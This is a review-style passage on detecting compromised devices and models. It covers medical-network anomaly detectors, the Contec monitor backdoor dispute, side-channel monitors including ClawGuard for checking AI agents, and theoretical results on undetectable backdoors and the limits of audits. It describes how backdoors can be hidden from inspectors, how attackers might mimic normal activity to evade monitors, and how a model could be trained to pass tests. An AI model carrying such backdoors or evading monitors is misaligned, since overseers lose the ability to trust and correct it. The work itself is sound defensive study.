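Goumidi and Pierre (2025), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in IoMT Networks Using Stacking Model*, included falsified data, but their "healthcare-specific" dataset combines answers from a US health survey with attacks they added, and 60% of its 253,680 records are anomalous. In their live test, they replaced the medical device with a small Arduino circuit board that sent 100 messages. This is a reasonable way to check that the software runs, but it provides little evidence about traffic from a real infusion pump.

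In *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection for IoMT Networks*, Zachos, Mantas and colleagues (2025) tuned and compared a range of algorithms for detecting anomalies in medical networks, and chose seven for a system that runs on Raspberry Pi computers. One of them, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around normal data. Another, the local outlier factor, looks for points in unusually sparse regions. A third, the *isolation forest*, splits the data at random until each point stands alone, which tends to take fewer splits for unusual points. The system used less than 1% of the processor's capacity with every algorithm, but only some of the seven detected attacks well.

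The University of Washington thesis also uses an isolation forest. The detector learns a device's normal behaviour in advance, then scores new events on a small computer near the device. It converts each score into a severity level and sends an alert to the software that a hospital's security staff already use. The thesis describes the detector as a way to flag unusual behaviour for investigation that does not explain what happened or who was responsible.

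### From a testbed to a working hospital

The thesis shows how much a detector's results can depend on the test data. When the author inserted obvious anomalies, the detector had an AUC of 1.000. On more realistic data, where normal and abnormal behaviour overlapped, the AUC fell to 0.783. The author could still keep the false-positive rate below 1% by adjusting the threshold, but the detector then missed some anomalies. Even at a 1% rate, a device that produced one event a minute would cause about 14 false alarms a day.

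Results about processing time and memory use are more likely to carry over. In the thesis, the program took about 23 milliseconds per event on hardware like a Raspberry Pi, compared with 5 in a virtual machine, and did not run out of memory. Together with Zachos and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that a hospital could run such detectors on cheap equipment.

Accuracy transfers less well from a testbed to a ward because the testbed may lack some of the ward's normal behaviour, such as staff moving monitors between patients, restarting them and borrowing equipment from other departments. Clinical models have a similar problem. Pastore and colleagues note that models trained on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single centre, can detect fewer real problems in another hospital, and they recommend setting thresholds locally.

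A hospital could first run a detector on its own traffic without letting it block anything. After a few weeks, staff would know how many alarms it raised and could check a sample of them. They could also stage attacks on spare devices that were not connected to patients. These trials would give a much better idea of the detector's false alarms than any published dataset, though they would not show how it handles every real attack.

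### What the Contec monitor sent

The Contec CMS8000 is a patient monitor that displays heart rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. An outside researcher who had found a flaw in it also gave CISA a recording of unusual network traffic. CISA then examined three versions of the monitor's built-in software. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that all three contained a fixed internet address that belonged to a university and had no apparent connection to a medical device maker or hospital.

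To see what the monitor would send, CISA built an isolated network with a computer at that address, created a fake patient and attached a blood-pressure cuff and other sensors. The monitor connected as soon as it started up and began sending the patient's details and sensor readings. It sent the data unencrypted through port 515, which is normally used for print jobs.

CISA also found a function that could copy files from the same address onto the monitor, replacing its software. The function did not check that the new files were genuine or record which files on the monitor it had replaced. Someone who controlled the address could therefore have taken over the monitor. CISA saw this function try to reach the university's address but did not see it connect. As of July 2025, the FDA knew of no attacks, injuries or deaths linked to the flaws.

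A traffic monitor could have detected repeated attempts to contact a public address, and readable patient data if a connection succeeded. But an anomaly detector trained after installation might well have missed the problem, because that contact would have been part of its baseline. A fixed rule barring patient monitors from contacting anything outside the hospital would have caught it without training.

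Traffic alone would not have revealed the function that replaced files, because it ran only when someone started an update. CISA found it by reading the software. The two methods can work together, since unusual traffic can give investigators a reason to examine a device more closely.

### Backdoor or poor design

A backdoor in a device is a function that users are not told about and that can let an outsider get around security controls. CISA argued that the file-copying function was very unlikely to be a normal update system because it kept no record of versions and did not verify the files. It also considered the numerical address suspicious, since manufacturers usually give an update server a name that someone can trace to them.

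Claroty, a security company for connected devices, disagreed. Its paper *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. In a hospital that did so, the readings would stay on the internal network. Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks. If a hospital had not followed the manual, the monitor would try to send the readings over the internet.

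Claroty could trigger an update only by pressing a button on the monitor during startup, which makes a secret remote takeover less plausible. This argument does not apply to the patient data, which the monitor sent automatically. In February 2025, CISA revised its advisory to say that the update function it had originally described starts when someone tries to update the device from its menu. CISA also added to the advisory a second update function, which Claroty had reported, but still said that the first could serve as a backdoor.

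A company would be unlikely to publish the address of a secret server, so the manuals are strong evidence of poor design, though they do not prove what the developers intended. The same traffic could be legitimate in one hospital and a leak in another, so a traffic monitor would have to record both the destination address and whether the packets left the building.

The dispute makes little difference to what a hospital should do. Claroty also recommends blocking the addresses and eventually replacing the monitors, because anyone who gained control of the address could exploit the monitors. Contec's early fixes did not solve the problem. One left the network connection off at startup, but the file-copying function could turn it back on. In July 2025, five months after its first warning, the FDA announced a Contec patch that removed the monitor's networking altogether.

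### What US law requires of device makers

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, sets security requirements for new "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. RAPS reports that the FDA interprets this broadly, to include devices that could connect unintentionally. When applying to sell such a device, a manufacturer must:

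- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address security flaws after sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- provide updates on a regular schedule for known unacceptable flaws, and as soon as possible for critical ones
- list the device's software components, including those from other suppliers.

The duty to monitor covers flaws in the product and does not require anyone to watch each device's traffic in a hospital. A manufacturer can also meet its duty to provide a patch long before hospitals install it.

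The FDA's guidance on meeting these requirements, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a version from June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the changes as minor and intended to align the guidance with new quality-management rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), the guidance includes recommendations on detecting and logging security events. If manufacturers follow them, investigators should have logs to examine as well as network traffic. The consultancy Exponent (2026) notes that the FDA's inspection manual has also included a section on cybersecurity since February 2026.

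These improvements will take years to reach many wards. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that section 524B does not apply to applications made before 29 March 2023. An older device has to meet the requirements only if its maker changes it in a way that needs a new FDA review. The FDA still has general authority over the safety of older devices, and it issued a recall of the Contec monitor in May 2025. A year later, US senator Tom Cotton asked the FDA and CISA to review all Chinese-made medical devices cleared before the 2023 requirements took effect (Cotton, 2026).

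## Monitoring through power use and electromagnetic emissions

Network monitoring can find only problems that change a device's traffic. Malware that is waiting for commands may send very little, and an image altered to fool a neural network may not affect the traffic at all. But every program runs on a processor, which uses electricity and gives off weak radio waves. A sensor at the power outlet or beside the case can record these signals, known as side channels, and an inspector can learn what they look like during normal operation.

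### Why computation leaves a physical trace

A processor is made of tiny electronic switches. Flipping a switch moves a small electric charge, so the processor's power use depends on how many switches flip and how often. Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, give the usual approximation:

P = α × C × V² × f

P is the power used for switching, in watts. The activity factor α is roughly the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle. C is the circuit's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency (cycles per second). Suppose a small chip has a capacitance of one billionth of a farad and runs at 1 volt and 1 billion cycles per second. A program with an activity factor of 0.1 uses 0.1 watts, and one that switches twice as much of the circuit in each cycle uses 0.2 watts.

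Different programs use different parts of the chip, so α changes from moment to moment. Many processors also raise V and f when they have more work to do. Because V is squared, raising both by 10% increases power by about a third.

The changing currents also turn the chip's wiring into a weak radio transmitter. The clock produces a steady signal, and the program's activity makes that signal stronger or weaker, much as sound does in AM radio. *REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari et al., 2019) explains that a loop therefore produces recognisable peaks in the radio spectrum. If each pass takes T seconds, the peaks are at the clock frequency plus and minus 1/T, 2/T and so on. On a 600 MHz processor, a loop that takes 10 microseconds per pass produces its first peaks at 599.9 and 600.1 MHz. If malware adds instructions to the loop, each pass takes longer and the peaks move closer to the clock frequency.

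Programs without regular loops are harder to recognise. *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfectly regular loop produces sharp peaks in the signal's spectrum, a slightly uneven loop produces wider bumps, and irregular work produces only a broad hump around the clock frequency, with few distinctive features. Side-channel monitoring therefore suits a pump or a sensor better than a laptop, as network monitoring does for much the same reason.

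Components on the circuit board smooth the power supply, so power measurements miss rapid changes that a radio receiver can still pick up. A receiver can also focus on one part of a chip, but it has to be close by and may pick up interference from other equipment.

The main advantage of an outside sensor is that it does not rely on the device's own software. An attacker who takes full control of a device can switch off its security program or forge its logs. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues point out that the same attack cannot take over a monitor that is completely separate from the device. The monitor also uses none of the device's memory or processing time.

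This independence has limits. As with network traffic, the baseline must come from a clean device. An attacker who controls the software also influences the signal, because the software determines what work the processor does. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might make malicious work resemble ordinary work closely enough to escape detection.

### Detecting malware at the power outlet

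In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) applied this approach to medical devices. They tested a pharmaceutical compounder they had bought at an auction. The machine, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, ran a version of Windows XP, and its manufacturer advised owners not to install software updates or the usual security programs. They also tested an industrial workstation of a kind that controls equipment in electrical substations.

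Hospitals knew little about how common malware infections of medical devices were. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs had recorded 207 such infections in 35 months, while the FDA's public databases contained almost no direct evidence of security problems.

The researchers added a small resistor to an ordinary power outlet and measured the voltage across it 250,000 times a second. This voltage is proportional to the current the device draws. They cut the recordings into five-second samples and summarised each with 18 numbers. Eight described the whole signal, such as its average and spread, and ten gave the energy in successive frequency bands up to 2,500 Hz. They trained three standard classifiers on labelled samples of normal and infected operation. For the compounder, normal operation included starting up, mixing and flushing the tubes.

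With malware it had met in training, WattsUpDoc was at least 94% accurate on the compounder and 99.5% accurate on the workstation. It did less well on malware left out of training, but the paper has two sets of figures for this. The introduction gives an accuracy of 84.2% for the compounder and 91.3% for the workstation. The results section and conclusion give 88.5% and 84.9%, and the results section adds the precision and recall:

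| Device | Accuracy on unseen malware | Precision | Recall (true-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounder | 88.5% | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| Workstation | 84.9% | 98.3% | 80.8% |

These results are weaker than they look because most of the samples were infected, 79% of the compounder's and 86% of the workstation's. Labeling every sample as infected would have achieved those same accuracies on the full datasets. Normal samples from the compounder were scarce because someone had to operate the machine and refill its liquids.

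Clark and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate, but one can be calculated from the table. For every 1,000 infected samples from the compounder, the system correctly flagged 921. At a precision of 93.5%, it must have wrongly flagged about 64 normal samples. An overall accuracy of 88.5% implies that there were about 240 normal samples, so the false-positive rate was roughly a quarter. The same calculation gives about 4% for the workstation. A device that runs all day produces 17,280 five-second samples, so these rates would mean about 4,500 false flags a day on the compounder and nearly 700 on the workstation.

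A hospital would therefore have to combine many samples before raising an alarm, as N-BaIoT does with packets. The researchers mainly intended WattsUpDoc to gather evidence of suspicious activity for someone to investigate later. Its error rates make it better suited to that than to disconnecting devices automatically. They tested it only on common malware of the time and a few simple imitations, and say it does not address malware designed to evade it.

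### Detecting altered inputs to a sealed neural network

The same kind of measurement can also show that a neural network is processing an unusual input. An *adversarial example* is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, consider a company that licenses a neural network as a sealed program on a *microcontroller*, a small computer on a single chip. The network might recognise pedestrians for a driver-assistance camera. The company can't see the network's activations, but it owns the chip and can measure the chip's power use.

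AdvScan relies on the unusual activations that usually occur when an altered input causes a wrong answer. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures of the digit 0 so that the network classified them as 6. The activations differed from those for ordinary zeros, and the power traces differed from those for genuine sixes. These differences are too small to see in raw recordings, so AdvScan needs a careful baseline.

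It builds the baseline from ordinary inputs, separately for each answer the network can give. In the researchers' detailed experiments, this took 101 power traces per answer. AdvScan filters each trace to keep a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity appeared consistently. It then picks one trace at random as a *template* and calculates the correlation between the template and each of the other 100:

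r = sum of (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(sum of (aᵢ − ā)² × sum of (bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the two traces at moment i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. A correlation of 1 means the traces have exactly the same shape. The 100 correlations show how much ordinary traces vary.

When a new input arrives, AdvScan records one trace and calculates its correlation with the template for the answer the network has just given. It then applies a *one-sample t-test*:

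t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

For a single new trace, x̄ is its correlation with the template, μ₀ is the average correlation in the baseline, s is the baseline's standard deviation, and n is 1. The test converts t into a *p-value*, the probability that an ordinary input would produce a difference at least this large. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000).

Suppose the baseline correlations average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A new trace with a correlation of 0.89 gives a t of −1. About a third of ordinary traces differ from the average by at least that much, so AdvScan accepts the input. A correlation of 0.85 gives a t of −5 and a p-value of about 3 in a million, so AdvScan flags it. If someone repeating the method set n to 100, the size of the baseline, they would be testing whether the baseline's average equals the new value, and the system would flag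 nearly two-thirds of ordinary inputs.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two types of microcontroller with networks that recognised handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands. Across 318,400 ordinary and altered inputs, AdvScan missed 40 altered ones, 24 of which were spoken commands, and raised no false alarms. It had not trained on any altered inputs, so the result does not depend on having seen a particular attack before.

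The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the alarm threshold and made the alterations gradually weaker. In all 500 trials, the alarm kept sounding for as long as the network gave a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but the trials covered only one strategy, starting from one picture in each of two datasets.

### What the AdvScan tests leave out

The measurements were easier to take than they would be on a sealed product. The researchers used a timing signal to mark when the network's last layer was running, because that layer showed the differences most clearly. They say a user could find that part of the recording by matching patterns instead, but the reported results relied on the timing signal. They also placed a resistor in the chip's supply line. The owner of a finished medical device would probably have to open it to do the same.

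The baseline applies only to one combination of device and model. Changing either requires a new baseline, and ageing of the chip may also require one. The user also needs ordinary inputs for every answer the network can give. The researchers took these inputs from the network's training data, which a company that licenses a sealed model may not have.

The absence of false alarms is hard to interpret because Paul and Zuzak do not say how many of the 318,400 inputs were ordinary. They checked that the baseline correlations roughly follow a normal distribution, but 100 values are little evidence about events that should happen once in 100,000 tries. Even if the threshold works as intended, a camera that analyses ten pictures a second would raise about nine false alarms a day. The rate could be higher for harmless pictures unlike those in the baseline, such as blurred ones.

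An alarm doesn't identify its cause, because a hardware fault or a change to the model could also alter the power trace. Paul and Zuzak argue that a security-critical system should investigate any such change, which is reasonable if alarms are rare.

AdvScan can run on the same microcontroller as the network or on a separate one. On the same chip, it finishes about 2.6 milliseconds after the network starts its calculation, so the system can hold back each answer until the check is complete. On a separate chip, it takes between 13 milliseconds and 0.9 seconds, depending on the connection. Sharing a chip gives up the main advantage of an outside sensor, since an attacker who took over the chip could disable the check. The check is still useful against an attacker who can only supply altered inputs, which is the kind the researchers assume.

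### Checking an AI agent's computer by radio

Forged logs could mislead an AI reviewer, so ClawGuard is designed to use radio signals to check whether an AI agent's computer is doing the tasks the agent planned. The plan must be stored where an attacker cannot change it.

Gan and colleagues divide an agent's work into *skills*, such as analysing a database or compressing a log file, which typically take several seconds. Each skill uses the processor, memory, storage and network differently, so it produces different radio emissions. The researchers placed two radio receivers near a laptop, choosing one frequency to track the processor and another to track the memory. Their main dataset has 12,232 recordings of 16 ordinary skills and 22 attacks.

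An attack may last only a moment and would hardly affect the average of a long recording, so ClawGuard divides each recording into overlapping half-second windows. It describes each window with 320 numbers covering the energy at different frequencies, the shape of the spectrum, bursts over time, and how the signals at the two receivers vary together.

These numbers drift as the laptop warms up and its surroundings change. In one set of recordings, they contained on average about 18 times as much information about the round of recording as about the skill. ClawGuard corrects each number x in two steps:

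z = (x − μ) / σ

corrected value = z − (β₀ + β₁ × T)

The first step removes differences between rounds of recording by using the average μ and standard deviation σ from the same round. The second subtracts the expected effect of the temperature T, using β₀ and β₁ fitted to the training data. For example, if z normally rises by 0.1 for each degree, the correction subtracts 0.1 per degree, so that readings taken at 50°C and 60°C can be compared.

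A classifier made of 500 decision trees labels each window of a recording as background, normal work or an attack, and these labels together determine the verdict on the whole recording. The researchers tested it on whole rounds left out of training. This is stricter than splitting the recordings at random, because recordings from the same round share temperature and radio interference.

ClawGuard detected all 1,650 attacks in a set of 11,800 recordings, with a false-positive rate of 1.16%, or about 118 false alarms. Attacks would be much rarer in practice. If 1 recording in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 8% of the alarms would be real. In another test on fewer recordings, the detector caught 83% to 86% of attacks.

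### The fault in ClawGuard's first measurements

Gan and colleagues had tuned one receiver to 1.8 GHz because they expected that frequency to reflect the processor's activity. They later surveyed frequencies from 1 to 3,000 MHz while the laptop was idle, calculating heavily or using its memory heavily, and found that the 1.8 GHz signal partly reflected the operating system changing the processor's speed. The detector had therefore been tracking changes in f as well as α in the power formula.

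The detector is supposed to work even when an attacker controls the operating system, but such an attacker could also change the speed settings. The detector's best result therefore depended partly on software that an attacker could control.

The researchers made new recordings at 80 and 800 MHz, which their survey had shown to be better indicators of processor and memory activity. ClawGuard then detected 90.3% of attacks and classified 88.3% of all recordings correctly, but it mistook 30% of the harmless background recordings for attacks. If 1 recording in 1,000 contained an attack, about 0.3% of alarms would be real.

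Gan and colleagues consider this result more relevant to real use than the first, and note that the detector is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss an attack. But a detector that flags nearly a third of harmless recordings would be of little use by itself. The results from the new session include 14 of the 22 attacks. The session covered only attacks and idle periods, so it did not test the harder task of distinguishing an attack from ordinary work.

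ClawGuard also cannot yet check an agent's work against a full plan. Its average F1 score fell from 0.894 when it had to distinguish three skills to 0.146 with 16, because skills that use the hardware in similar ways produce similar signals. The design includes a step that compares the sequence of skills with the plan, but the researchers have left a large-scale test of it for later. Their main results measure performance on the narrower task of detecting whether a recording contains an attack.

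The researchers also used the agent software's own records to find the active part of each recording. They treated these records as labels for the experiment, but a real system would need a separately stored schedule.

### Training data, portability and cost

The three systems have different practical requirements:

| | WattsUpDoc | AdvScan | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Resistor in the power outlet | Resistor in the chip's supply line | Two radio receivers near the computer |
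| Training data | Normal and infected samples | About 100 normal traces for each possible answer | Recordings of ordinary skills and attacks |
| Use on another device | Trained separately on each of two devices | Needs a new baseline | Limited without recalibration |
| Equipment cost | Described as low, with no price given | No price given; can use the chip's own converter | About $1,500 |

AdvScan is the easiest to train because it needs no examples of attacks. This works because the network does the same calculation each time and AdvScan compares each trace only with others that led to the same answer. ClawGuard tried anomaly detectors too, but they did little better than chance because ordinary skills varied so much that many attacks fell within the normal range. WattsUpDoc needs infected samples, but not many samples overall. Its accuracy on the compounder improved little after about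 500 samples, or roughly 42 minutes of recordings.

Even two copies of the same product can have slightly different signals. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues found that clock frequency varies between copies and over time, which moves the peaks that identify a program. They correct for this by expressing each frequency relative to the clock:

normalised frequency = (f − clock frequency) / clock frequency

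Suppose a loop takes 1,000 clock cycles. On a device with a 100 MHz clock, its first upper peak is at 100.1 MHz. On a copy that runs at 101 MHz, the peak is at 101.101 MHz. The normalised frequency, which is the peak's distance from the clock frequency divided by the clock frequency, is 0.001 in both cases. With this normalisation and other adjustments, REMOTE could train on one copy and monitor others, with a true-positive rate above 99.9% and a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Two earlier systems could not maintain high accuracy under such variation. The tests included a syringe pump program, but the researchers ran it on general-purpose circuit boards, so the result may not apply to a commercial pump.

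A detector trained on one model of hardware may be less accurate on another. In *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise normal use and seven kinds of network attack from the radio emissions of one network adapter. Its average F1 score was 80.7% on that adapter but 69.5% on four others. Further training with 10% of the new adapter's training data raised the score to 79.4%. A buyer might therefore need only a short calibration for each model, but the researchers used the same measuring equipment throughout.

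Processors with several cores are also harder to monitor because the cores' signals overlap. Bae and colleagues separated the signals on a four-core Raspberry Pi by holding a fine probe over a chosen point for each core. Their detector had an AUC above 0.995 on every core. Finding the right points took about ten hours, and each new type of chip would need its own search. They also fixed the clock speed, and the only abnormal activity they report testing was a file-search command. Their method requires opening the device's case, which could cause compliance problems, so they suggest that manufacturers build in external measurement ports.

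A sensor at the outlet is the easiest for a hospital to install because staff would not have to open the device or change its software. Clark and colleagues imagined putting the electronics in a small adapter between the plug and the wall. ClawGuard's $1,500 may be reasonable for a computer that runs a valuable AI agent, but spending that much on every pump on a ward would be expensive. Calibration could cost more than the sensors if staff had to repeat it for each device or after each software update.

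## What inspection cannot guarantee

Better sensors and more training data would reduce many of an inspector's errors, but some limits would remain however good the inspector became, the simplest of which comes from counting.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor whose trigger is a string of k random bits, and an inspector with black-box access tries n different strings. Until one of them matches, the target answers exactly as a clean model would, so its answers give no clue about what to try next. There are 2^k possible strings, which gives:

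probability of finding the trigger ≤ n / 2^k

A trigger of 40 random bits (k = 40) holds about as much information as eight or nine random letters. There are about 1.1 trillion possible triggers, so a billion queries have about a 0.1% chance of finding the right one. At 1,000 queries a second, a billion queries take 12 days, and reaching an even chance of success takes 17 years. Adding another 20 bits would make the search a million times longer.

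The bound assumes that only one string works and that a nearly correct string has no effect. If 100 strings work, the bound is 100 times higher. An inspector with the weights may also do better by working backwards from the model to a trigger instead of guessing. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme.

Random tests can also miss faults that nobody planted. If a fault affects a share q of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss it is (1 − q)^n. If a fault affects one input in a million, 100,000 random tests will all miss it about 90% of the time.

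### Rice's theorem and finite networks

An inspector that can read the target's code does not have to guess inputs, but it is still limited by Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Under this theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property depends only on what a program does, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

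No checker can always tell whether a program will ever leak a password. If one could, an engineer could use it to find out whether any program A eventually stops. The engineer would write a new program that silently runs A and then leaks a password. The new program would leak the password exactly when A stops, so checking it for leaks would reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every A.

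Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial requirement on its behaviour. However, the theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular model, and they suggest building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. The theorem also does not cover questions about a program's structure. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can settle by counting them.

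The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory, whereas a real neural network is finite. If the network's inputs have a fixed size, an inspector could in principle try them all, but in practice this would take too long. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 2^6272 possible versions.

Verifiers can use cleverer methods than trying every input, but these can also be slow. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a 2017 proof that checking robustness is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output zero when their input is negative. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly. A *complete* verifier always reaches the right answer but may take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. An *incomplete* verifier is faster but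 may fail to confirm that a safe network is safe.

The same distinction applies to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a checker can determine if a transformer that accepts or rejects texts will accept at least one. No checker can do this in every case for an idealised transformer with no limit on the length of the text. It becomes possible if the text has a maximum length or if the transformer calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. But the worst cases remain so hard that Sälzer and colleagues consider a fully reliable automatic check practically intractable.

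A verifier also needs a precise definition of the property it is verifying. It can check whether changing each pixel in an image by one shade could ever alter a network's output, but nobody has an equally precise definition of "this model will not deceive its users".

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

Rice's theorem does not rule out an inspector that finds most real backdoors. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient inspector will find. An inspector is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

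A bank might pay an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps by a few cents in the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on sample applications, but these will almost never include one that the company has altered.

The theorem about black-box inspectors applies to any classifier, however the company trained it. It assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. If they exist, the company can plant a backdoor such that no efficient inspector can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some altered applications does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

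The theorems about white-box inspectors are stronger in one way, because the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. But they cover only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A bank that verified every other step would still miss the backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers.

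These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out a weakness in the white-box result based on lattice problems, a type of geometric puzzle used in cryptography. Someone without the key could efficiently produce better adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

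*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the white-box results to deeper networks, specifically image classifiers of the kind people download and use. The table shows what each result covers.

| Result | Target | What the inspector sees | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
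| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Random-feature networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA, or finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables, is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with many layers | All the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
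| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the others | All the weights | None |

Choudhary and colleagues prove that an inspector cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one with random noise added to its weights. A buyer with a trusted copy of the original weights could still notice that they had changed. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But buyers often have no trusted copy, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

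The result from Bogdanov and colleagues holds however much computing power the inspector has. If the first layer compresses n input values into m, any inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million values to 100 would limit the advantage to about 1%. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, and they need cryptographic assumptions to show that nobody else can do this. The first layer must also stay fixed during training, but developers don't usually train large models this way.

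### Ways around the theorems

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn this rule through training, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the backdoor does not work.

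Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn. The defender still has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest part. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

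Another approach is to wait until a suspicious input arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
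4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

The class is *defendable* if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who chose it, as many do in practice, could always make the two cases look alike.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to a maximum of one half. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' outputs on the input in question. The random inputs hardly ever trigger a very rare backdoor, so the new function does not include it. Repeating this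 with fresh inputs and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

Rare backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, where the defender already has the suspicious input, although they are harder to find by searching.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. No efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong method of scrambling programs exist. Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an end point 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must use one of these deep end points, so the defender can flag any input that goes that far.

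Removing a backdoor does not necessarily require finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without knowing whether they carry germs. They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates:

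answer = P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

The two u's cancel, and P almost never receives the original sum, so an error planted on that sum does no harm. If the wrong sums are scattered at random, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with 101 values of u and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to about 1% or less.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this method to machine-learning models using only black-box access. It works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, so an attacker cannot break them by altering the model. But nobody has shown that reading a brain scan or answering a legal question meets them. The method guarantees only that the cleaned answers are accurate on average and do not depend on the backdoor,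 so individual answers can still be wrong.

### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit because queries can reveal a fault but cannot show that a model has none. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model will behave. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

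One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers that look unbiased. With access to the activations, the auditor could test whether a classifier can predict from them if the user is liberal or conservative. If it cannot, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers. This is not proof, because the activations might hold the information in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

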